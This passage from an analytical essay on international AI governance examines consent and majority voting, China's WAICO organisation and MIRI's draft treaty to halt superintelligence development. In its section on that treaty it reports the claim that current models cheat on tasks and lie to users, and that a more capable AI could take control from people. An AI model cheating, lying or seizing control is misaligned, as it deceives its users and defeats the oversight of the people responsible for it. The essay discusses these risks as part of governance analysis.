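Finally, states already live under rules they did not individually accept. Laurence Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) discusses examples from counter-terrorism, the environment and human rights. Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) found that in competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, the formal requirement of consent had mostly survived, but powerful states often got around it by acting alone or through informal bodies. One example is the Financial Action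 Task Force's pressure on Pakistan. If consent has already lost much of its force, the argument goes, states might as well replace it openly with fairer ways of making decisions.

The first three steps are strong, but the fourth is weaker because many of the examples rest on earlier consent. States bound by resolution 1540 had joined the UN, and states outvoted in the chemical weapons organisation had ratified its treaty. These cases show that states will sometimes accept a procedure whose results they may dislike, but not that a majority can bind a state that never accepted the procedure. Guzman wanted to relax the requirement of consent and give international organisations more room to issue norms that some of their members oppose, but he did not propose a world parliament.

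### Could a majority bind Arden?

Suppose that nine states vote to apply the limit to Arden anyway. Arden's government would say that its citizens never agreed to this and cannot vote out the people who decided it. A majority of states may also represent a minority of people. In the General Assembly, the smallest members could in theory form a two-thirds majority with only about 8 percent of the world's population.

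The nine can answer that their citizens never agreed to Arden's risks either. The UN's advisers argued similarly in 2024 that leaving AI to a few developers and their host countries would impose its effects on most people without giving them a say. Neither side clearly has the better claim to legitimacy. The nine's claim would be stronger if they asked Arden only to prevent serious harm to others than if they also told it how to use AI in its own schools and courts.

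Compliance is a bigger problem for the nine. Helfer argues that binding unwilling states subjects more states to a rule but can also lead more of them to break it. The trade-off disappears when each state wants to follow a rule once the others do. That might be true of an agreed format for reporting AI accidents, but not of a limit on training, because Arden would profit from continuing to train while everyone else stopped. The vote would not get inspectors into Arden's data centres either. The nine would need some other pressure, such as refusing to sell Arden chips, which they could apply without claiming that it was legally bound.

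Members could also abuse their votes. Those with weak AI industries could vote for limits that hurt Arden's companies and call them safety measures. Krisch's findings suggest another danger, that strong states gain most when consent matters less. Requiring consent protects a small country from both dangers, but not from trade threats, as governments learned when the United States opposed the carbon rules for shipping. It also lets a powerful holdout demand payment for its agreement. Fair voting rules and independent judges would reduce the risk of abuse, but states would have to agree to those too.

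The outcome depends heavily on which country Arden is. If Arden is the United States or China, the Security Council cannot act against it and the General Assembly can only make recommendations, even if there are legal arguments against requiring its consent.

If Arden is a smaller state that lets foreign companies build data centres to avoid the rules, the Council could order it to admit inspectors and cut off its supply of chips if it refused. The United States and China would have a reason to support this if they had already accepted limits, since neither would want the other's companies to move a forbidden training run abroad. A Council order could therefore close gaps in an agreement between the leading states, much as resolution 1540 did for weapons treaties that terrorists could not join. Britain, France and Russia could also veto the order, and any of them could demand something in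 return for not doing so.

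## The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 states began signing an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China proposed it and did most of the work of setting it up. Unlike the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, WAICO has its own treaty, which provides for a council, a staff and a budget. Members will pay annual dues and take on few other obligations, which helps explain why it formed quickly.

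### From proposal to signing

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to India's World, the proposal built on China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 declaration, and on a later plan to give developing countries AI infrastructure and expertise. Early descriptions were ambitious. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) mentioned a platform for sharing technology, an "equity adjustment mechanism" and a rapid response unit.

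For almost a year no government announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Then 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37, and by 12 August China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, put it at 38.

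China calls all 38 "founding members", but they become parties only once they have ratified the agreement and it has entered into force. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the text of the decision in Beijing Daily (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first state to ratify and preparations for the organisation were continuing. On 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's prime minister had then signed a decree accepting the agreement.

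### Whether the organisation exists yet

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026). The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency required 18, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required 65.

The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) states that the WAICO agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, which would suggest that WAICO already exists, but the site gives the same date for Russia's decree and has probably confused the two. Many Russian government decrees take effect seven days after publication, so the date fits a decree published around 18 November. The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, of Russia's acceptance, according to the news agency Tatar-inform (2026), and Russia is not bound before the ministry does so.

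Even if Russia notified China at once, that would make only two ratifications. None of these reports names a third state, and China would have had good reason to publicise one. WAICO therefore probably did not legally exist at the end of November 2026, though it needed only one more ratification.

In November the signatories met in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the meeting the organisation's first summit. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other states liked the idea. If the agreement was not yet in force, the signatories could discuss such a department but the Council could not create it.

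The low threshold will let WAICO start early, but perhaps with very few members. Magliveras worries that it could begin with three states and end up as little more than a bilateral arrangement. A body that small would also have a weak claim to recognition by non-members, since the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion relied on the UN's large membership.

### What the agreement contains

Article 2 of the agreement sets four aims, which are to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal with AI's risks. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help them train people, encourage joint research and open-source software, and coordinate national strategies,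 rules and technical standards. It is also meant to support the UN's work on AI governance.

Any state can join, whatever its political system, if the Council approves its application. The Council can also grant observer status, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

WAICO will have two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member has a seat and one vote in the Council, which makes decisions and elects its chair at a yearly session. The Secretariat carries out the decisions. The agreement calls for a fair geographical balance in choosing the chair and staff but does not require regions to take turns, as Anna Sytnik points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik is a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies. She also notes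 that WAICO will have no permanent independent scientific body, although it plans to work on technical standards.

The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. A fairly small group could therefore take a decision on a day when many members were absent:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
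|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. These would be right only if one of the states present abstained and the rules did not count an abstention as a vote. China has no veto, so if all 38 signatories joined, attended and voted, it would need twelve other members to vote with it to block a decision.

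Under Article 9, the Council will set each member's annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra one for the poorest. The Council can also take a member's level of development into account. The article also allows WAICO to earn income from joint projects and accept donations from governments, companies, individuals and others, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes.

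According to Sytnik, the agreement does not cap the share one donor can provide, require a public register of donations or set up a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for much of WAICO's work on technical standards that would affect its own products. The Council could refuse the money, but members that benefited from the work would have little reason to vote against it.

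Members settle disputes by consultation, and none can force another into arbitration. A member can leave with at least one year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

### What members consent to

The agreement deals clearly with two of the four moments of consent, joining and leaving. A state joins by ratifying or, if it did not sign, by applying to the Council. It can leave without giving a reason, but must wait four times as long as a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wait is unlikely to be a burden because membership places few restrictions on states.

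WAICO's members do not consent to inspection. None of the functions in Article 3 involves checking what a state or company does with AI, and a developer in a member state could do a training run of any size without telling the organisation. WAICO has no limits to enforce, so it does not need sanctions, and a member that ignored its recommendations would face at most a consultation. A scholar writing on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a stronger WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and do some monitoring.

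It is less clear whether members have agreed to accept new rules. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might issue legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty. This seems doubtful, because coordinating rules is different from making them, and under the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion members cannot add to an organisation's powers by vote. Russia seems to share this doubt. Its government accepted the agreement by decree, but its law on treaties would have required parliament to ratify membership if the organisation's decisions would legally bind Russia.

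WAICO could still affect how countries use AI. If its members adopt a common technical standard for medical software, for example, companies that want to sell in those countries will follow it.

WAICO could in theory take on inspection later through a second treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in most countries. However, that agency's statute already provided for inspectors, and both superpowers were members from the start. WAICO's members would have to agree on an inspectorate with no such provision to build on, for civilian AI only, and without the United States.

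### Who joined

Most signatories have no frontier developers, so even strict rules on frontier AI would burden them little, and they stand to gain from the practical help China has offered. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Sytnik adds that China has promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and centres for applying AI, which it will set up with regional groups. She argues that the UN can offer a place to discuss principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models.

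Iran's reasons are more specific. At the Beijing meeting, its officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", by which Iran mainly means American sanctions. One official said that China had the technology, while Iran could offer specialists and places to use it. Iran also called for action against military uses of AI, although the agreement excludes these from WAICO's work.

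Serbia is one of the few European signatories. Its decision to join was unsurprising because China has invested heavily there, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university site.

### Who stayed out

No member of the G7 or the EU has signed. Western governments probably object to an organisation that China leads and that has little to do with human rights. Ludovika found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO, apart from references to safe use. Magliveras suggests that the EU has no interest because it already has its own AI Act. This can't be the main reason, since WAICO does not require members to change their laws and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI after adopting the Act.

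Some of China's partners also did not join. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention WAICO, which states had founded in Shanghai the day before the conference opened. Sytnik thinks India wants to speak for developing countries itself and might join if WAICO gave its members real influence. Ludovika cites Pakistan, India's rival and one of the original signatories, as another reason India has not signed. The Emirates have joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, and Saudi Arabia relies on agreements with American companies.

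Some governments want to keep both options open. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, is still considering an invitation to join WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. According to Sytnik, Washington has since drafted a warning that states joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American alliance. The WAICO agreement does not forbid belonging to both. But if the United States carried out the threat, a state might have to choose between Chinese training places and American chips, and several signatories might decide not to ratify.

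### Comparing it with fourteen other arrangements

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO with fourteen other instruments and institutions for governing AI. They finished their draft in June 2026, before states signed the agreement, so they had to rely on China's description of its plans. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

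The researchers chose prominent cases from four groups: Western bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies in the Global South, and Chinese initiatives. They read public documents for each one and gave it three main scores. The first, orientation, measures how much emphasis the documents put on different principles. Each principle scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the scores combine as follows:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

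A positive score means that an arrangement stresses sovereignty and development more than rights and safety. The second score, breadth, runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The third gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are some of the results:

| Arrangement | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (out of 5) |
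|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues argue that no existing organisation combines membership open to all, without a test of political values, with an agenda built around development, and they conclude that WAICO would fill this gap. A separate score for development supports part of their argument. None of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements made reducing the divide between countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did.

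The gap is less clear than the study suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is open to all, gets the top score for development and is only half a point below China's 2023 initiative on orientation, so one different judgment by a coder could erase that difference. The study did not test whether different coders would agree. Openness also counts towards orientation, so a body with open membership may score higher on both measures. WAICO's scores come from political announcements, which tend to be broader and more generous than the negotiated texts used to score some of the others.

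WAICO's low score for machinery is already out of date. The signed agreement provides a charter, a secretariat, voting rules, a way to fund a budget and membership rules, so WAICO might now score four or five out of five. The score counts an arrangement's parts regardless of their powers, so a five would put WAICO level with the EU AI Act, under which regulators can fine companies.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that the agreement would set no political conditions for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. The first two predictions have proved right. The third looks right so far, although Brazil and Serbia, which belong to the Partnership, have signed the agreement. But critics who see WAICO as a tool of Chinese influence would have predicted the same, so the results do not help much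 in choosing between the two views.

### Development or influence

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that, when the organisation's founding was announced, Guterres said that every nation "needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Kazakhstan's president said it could become a leading institution. WAICO offers training, technology and a vote equal to China's to countries that have never been invited to join a Western club on AI.

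Critics reply that equal votes matter less than who prepares the decisions. China hosts the headquarters, acts as depositary and has by far the largest AI industry among the signatories. Sytnik, who is broadly sympathetic to the project, describes it as part of China's long effort to spread its technical standards. China already does this by proposing rules in international committees and writing its requirements into contracts and aid programmes. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation can influence how the world uses AI without formal authority.

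Both views can be right. China can train thousands of officials and engineers who need the training, and they may go home knowing Chinese systems best and recommend them to their governments. American and European aid has often worked similarly. A poor country might sensibly accept the offer, just as many states joined Intelsat under American management. Intelsat's members later negotiated a smaller role for the United States. WAICO's members start with equal votes, but they may find it harder to reduce China's influence if it comes from gifts and staff.

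Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely serve as a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take to larger forums such as the UN. That would suit China, which could speak with dozens of governments behind it, both in those forums and in its separate talks with the United States. It would also suit members that have little influence in the larger forums on their own. They could still outvote China in the Council, at least on paper. Whether they would dare to may depend on how much of the budget China provides, and the Council has not yet set the scale of dues.

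## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

WAICO's members promise very little. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement under which states would stop building more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, wrote its fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, as an example for governments to work from. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

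### The argument for a halt

Artificial superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and his co-authors argue that developers are not on track to control such a system. Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A much more capable system with aims of its own could permanently take control from people. Companies that see the danger keep going because they expect their rivals to, so a halt to development would have to cover everyone.

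The drafters think that even a ten percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at ten percent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Such figures are guesses, but the case for a halt depends less on their precision than on whether a halt would work and whether something less drastic would be enough.

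### Two governments and a technical body

All the parties form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so each has a veto. It adopts the budget, which only its members fund, and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either Council member can veto the Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the main limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

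Other parties have no vote. The Council can invite them to its discussions, and they can suggest amendments, which it can ignore. The drafters expect powerful states to negotiate for seats, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council might never grow beyond its first two members. The Council is more like a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent. The commentary compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto.

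In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November draft leaves much more of the checking to the two governments, which already have satellites and spies. Neither would rely on an agency's word alone for its security, and giving an agency an intelligence service good enough to satisfy them would be unprecedented. The Technical Body therefore sets standards, collects reports and must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments.

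### How the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other

This approach comes from the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no inspectorate. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side watched the other with its own satellites and other sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them.

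The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors. For thirteen years, each side could keep a team at the gates of a former missile factory in the other's country. The team could weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

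Each government judged the evidence for itself. If it thought the other was cheating, it could complain, and eventually stop complying too. This gave both governments a reason to comply, but nobody could settle a dispute between them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, and accused the United States of non-compliance. New START has since expired.

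Missiles are also easier to count than training runs. These treaties limited only the two countries that made them, while the AI draft would let two governments decide what every other party may build.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100 and sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
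| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| A cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The treaty would ban training above the level of computation at which Trager and colleagues would require only a licence. This limit is far below what GPT-4 needed, and the drafters count 50 to 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They set it low because better methods let developers get more from the same computation each year, and because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but could do only a little further training on them.

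Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold, move it to a declared facility if necessary and register it. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. According to an appendix to the same report, the smallest clusters would take about two years. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips by its size, heat and power lines, but a few dozen chips would fit in an ordinary office. The drafters also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

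The Technical Body would track new chips from the factory onwards. At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power readings and limits on the speed of connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. How soon such methods could be reliable is unsettled.

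### How long sixteen chips would take

A group that stayed just within the registration threshold could own 16 H100s without telling anyone. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that some developers use for training. The drafters assume that the chips achieve half of this in practice:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, the cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of full speed, it would take about five years to reach the ban threshold.

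The calculation also shows how important it is to find the larger clusters. Four groups that managed to link their chips could reach the ban's threshold in six months, while a hidden data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in under three hours.

As AI methods improve, the threshold would offer less protection even if nobody hid anything. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To offer the same protection, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which the drafters call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

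### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

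Each state would need an agency to penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. Biological weapons inspectors would have faced a similar problem.

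American courts might also object. Since 1946, the United States has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. Nuclear weapons research began in secret, whereas AI researchers around the world have already published much of what they know.

### Inspections and breaches

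Any party can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. If the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

The draft treaty borrows this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule that makes a chemical inspection hard to block. Both Council members must agree to an inspection, even when one of them is the accused. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, while countries such as Brazil and India would have no veto.

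The Council also could not find the United States or China in breach of the treaty without that country's own vote, although MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. An accused state has five days to explain itself. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from seizing chips to sabotage and air strikes.

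The drafters could reply that the United States and China would be watching each other anyway. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site for every approved training run, and each government would have its own intelligence. This is a fair answer for those two countries, because either could respond to cheating by resuming its own training, but a smaller party that suspected one of them could not make that threat.

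### What the two powers would have to accept

The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres and give them a veto over all but the smallest training runs. It would also have to sell chips to China more freely, because sales between parties would normally be approved. American AI companies would have to stop developing their main product. If the president submitted the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote for it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban even though it would have cost American companies almost nothing.

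China would have to accept American inspectors, let Americans interview its scientists, and agree that other parties must offer asylum to Chinese whistleblowers. Its chip makers would suffer the most, because they are trying to catch up and the draft bans research on better chip manufacturing and lets the United States veto any purchase of foreign equipment. In return, China would get an equal vote, more American chips and an end to the race with American developers.

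*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The drafters list the loss of this lead as a drawback of their plan, but the draft would keep the United States from extending its lead but wouldn't eliminate it, since both countries would keep the models they already had. Chinese officials might see this as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, although here both sides would stop at the same time.

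The draft also has no article on signature or ratification, and it never says when it would enter into force, although it counts several deadlines from that date. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, it would therefore enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That would be simple if the United States and China negotiated alone, but if twenty states negotiated, any one of them could block the agreement. MIRI published an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the admission that its writers were "not well-versed in international law".

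The two Council members can amend any article by agreement, and the amendment binds everyone. States that joined without a Council seat would therefore be consenting in advance to any changes those two members agreed on. A state that opposed an amendment could only leave, whereas under tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization it could at least object to a rule.

### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in AI chips, so the agreement could not work without access to its factories. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not accept it as a party.

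The drafters suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by its principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its reactors through an arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement for AI could probably get inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories, but the draft would need other changes. Article I bars non-parties from owning or operating chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence unless someone supervises them, and Article VI normally bans sales of chip-making machines to non-parties. Unless negotiators wrote an exception for Taiwan, the agreement could shut down its most important supplier.

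The clause on Protective Actions is riskier, because China could attack a Taiwanese factory and claim that it was helping a forbidden project. The draft forbids annexation and the use of such claims as a pretext, but the Council would judge whether the attack was justified, and China could veto a finding against itself. Taiwan would be unlikely to accept this without separate guarantees.

### States that stay out

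A treaty binds only its parties. Much of the draft's pressure on non-parties respects this rule because it works through promises the parties make about their own conduct. Parties may refuse to sell chips to non-parties, impose sanctions or deny visas, unless their other commitments forbid it. They can also promise not to retaliate against one another for acting against a non-party.

Article XII of the draft treaty lets any party sabotage or bomb facilities in a non-party state if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Article II makes such evidence easier to find, because it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A university in a non-party state could therefore become a target by training a model much smaller than GPT-4, though any attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

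The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack. The parties also cannot authorise one another to bomb a state that never joined. The Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and a state that joined because of an unlawful threat of force would not be bound.

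Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. These examples show that governments sometimes attack or sabotage other countries' facilities, but they don't show that the law allows it. The drafters' stronger, practical argument is that states which believed a superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone would act whatever the law said, so an agreement might as well set conditions for doing so. But only the Security Council could clearly make such a strike lawful without the target's consent, and Britain, France or Russia could veto its approval.

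Abecassis has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. The description fits Article XII well, though it might discourage states that would join an inspection agency but not an alliance.

### Leaving the agreement

The draft copies the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause, under which a state decides for itself whether its supreme interests require it to leave. The length of notice varies between agreements:

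| Agreement | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea; other parties dispute whether it validly left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

MIRI's draft requires parties to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre. Developers have built such a facility in as little as four months, so parties with a longer notice period might still be waiting to leave when the outsider began training. This reasoning assumes that the parties could neither predict nor prevent the outsider's purchase of chips.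 If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

A state remains bound during the notice period, but an ordinary withdrawal clause lets it use that time to build data centres, stockpile chips, hire researchers and write the code for its first forbidden training run. Under the drafters' assumptions, a state with 100,000 H100s could train a model with a hundred times the permitted computation within twelve days of leaving. Notice alone would give other states time to respond but would not make the departure safe.

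The draft requires a departing state to send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues found no precedent that goes this far. The rule might work against a small state that depends on imported chips, but it is hard to imagine the United States shipping its data centres abroad after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave. A departing state that is a Council member can also veto the destination.

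The drafters mention stronger safeguards they left out of the text. For example, each power could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working without regular approval from several states. Either would make leaving the treaty much harder, but would also give a rival control over equipment that hospitals and banks might depend on.

A party might also want the agreement to end because it had succeeded. Finke reviewed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined success in advance. The MIRI draft has no end date and sets no test for lifting the limits, though MIRI suggests some elsewhere, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems. Either Council member could therefore keep the halt in place for everyone by refusing to change it. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work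 out when development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. This would protect states from a permanent ban, but a company that expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to race.

### Objections and replies

The drafters concede that the United States and China would not agree to the treaty now, though many people's first objection is that they never would. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a near miss, and that it helps to have a text ready. The two countries could start with much smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and then giving advance notice of large training runs. Public concern can grow quickly, but a government that became frightened of AI might decide to build the most powerful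 system first, especially if it distrusted its rival more than the technology.

Others would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that a dangerous model might exist before anyone recognised it. Governments would then have to control how people used that model as well as how developers trained new ones, which would be far more intrusive. The draft already has a version of this problem, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, and models have become much more capable since. An agreement based on the draft would therefore probably need tighter rules for running models.

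Some people who share the drafters' fears think a shorter pause would be enough, because moderately advanced AI could help researchers find out how to make superintelligence safe. They argue that a long ban on training would also slow the safety research it was meant to allow time for. The drafters reply that a model capable of working out how to make superintelligence safe might be too dangerous to trust with the task. Neither side can prove its case without building such a model. The agreement could accommodate a compromise, because the Technical Body can already allow larger runs for safety evaluations, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

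The draft would also give governments new powers to track chips, watch researchers and approve training, which an authoritarian state could abuse. The drafters reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with even fewer limits on their power. They suggest narrow legal powers and more openness as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because a government that doubted this would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a doubtful danger.

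Finally, some critics think the draft is too weak because it keeps the chips, so a state that broke the agreement could start training at once. If the parties destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on inspectors to notice a breach and on other states to stop it in time. If the United States or China broke the agreement, probably only the other would be strong enough to stop it.

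## What leading states would need before they agree

An AI organisation with its own treaty cannot exist until some states accept that treaty, but the treaty doesn't have to contain the limits that the organisation will one day enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened nearly thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its work. The chemical weapons organisation was created after the two largest owners of the weapons had largely decided to give them up. MIRI's plan follows this second order, with governments deciding to stop first and then building a body to check that everyone has stopped. People who doubt that an AI agency is possible often reason in the same order, arguing that nobody can build an organisation to enforce limits because the United States and China do not agree on them. This confuses agreeing on limits with agreeing to create an organisation.

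States could therefore create an AI agency with a modest job and argue about limits later. Whether a modest start leads anywhere is disputed.

### Starting with an easy agreement

The ozone treaties are the best example in favour of starting with a modest agreement. In 1985 states signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to limit the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut the main ones by half, and in 1990 to phase them out. The United States and China could similarly begin by telling an agency about their largest training runs. Its staff would learn to check the reports, and each government would find out whether the other reported honestly.

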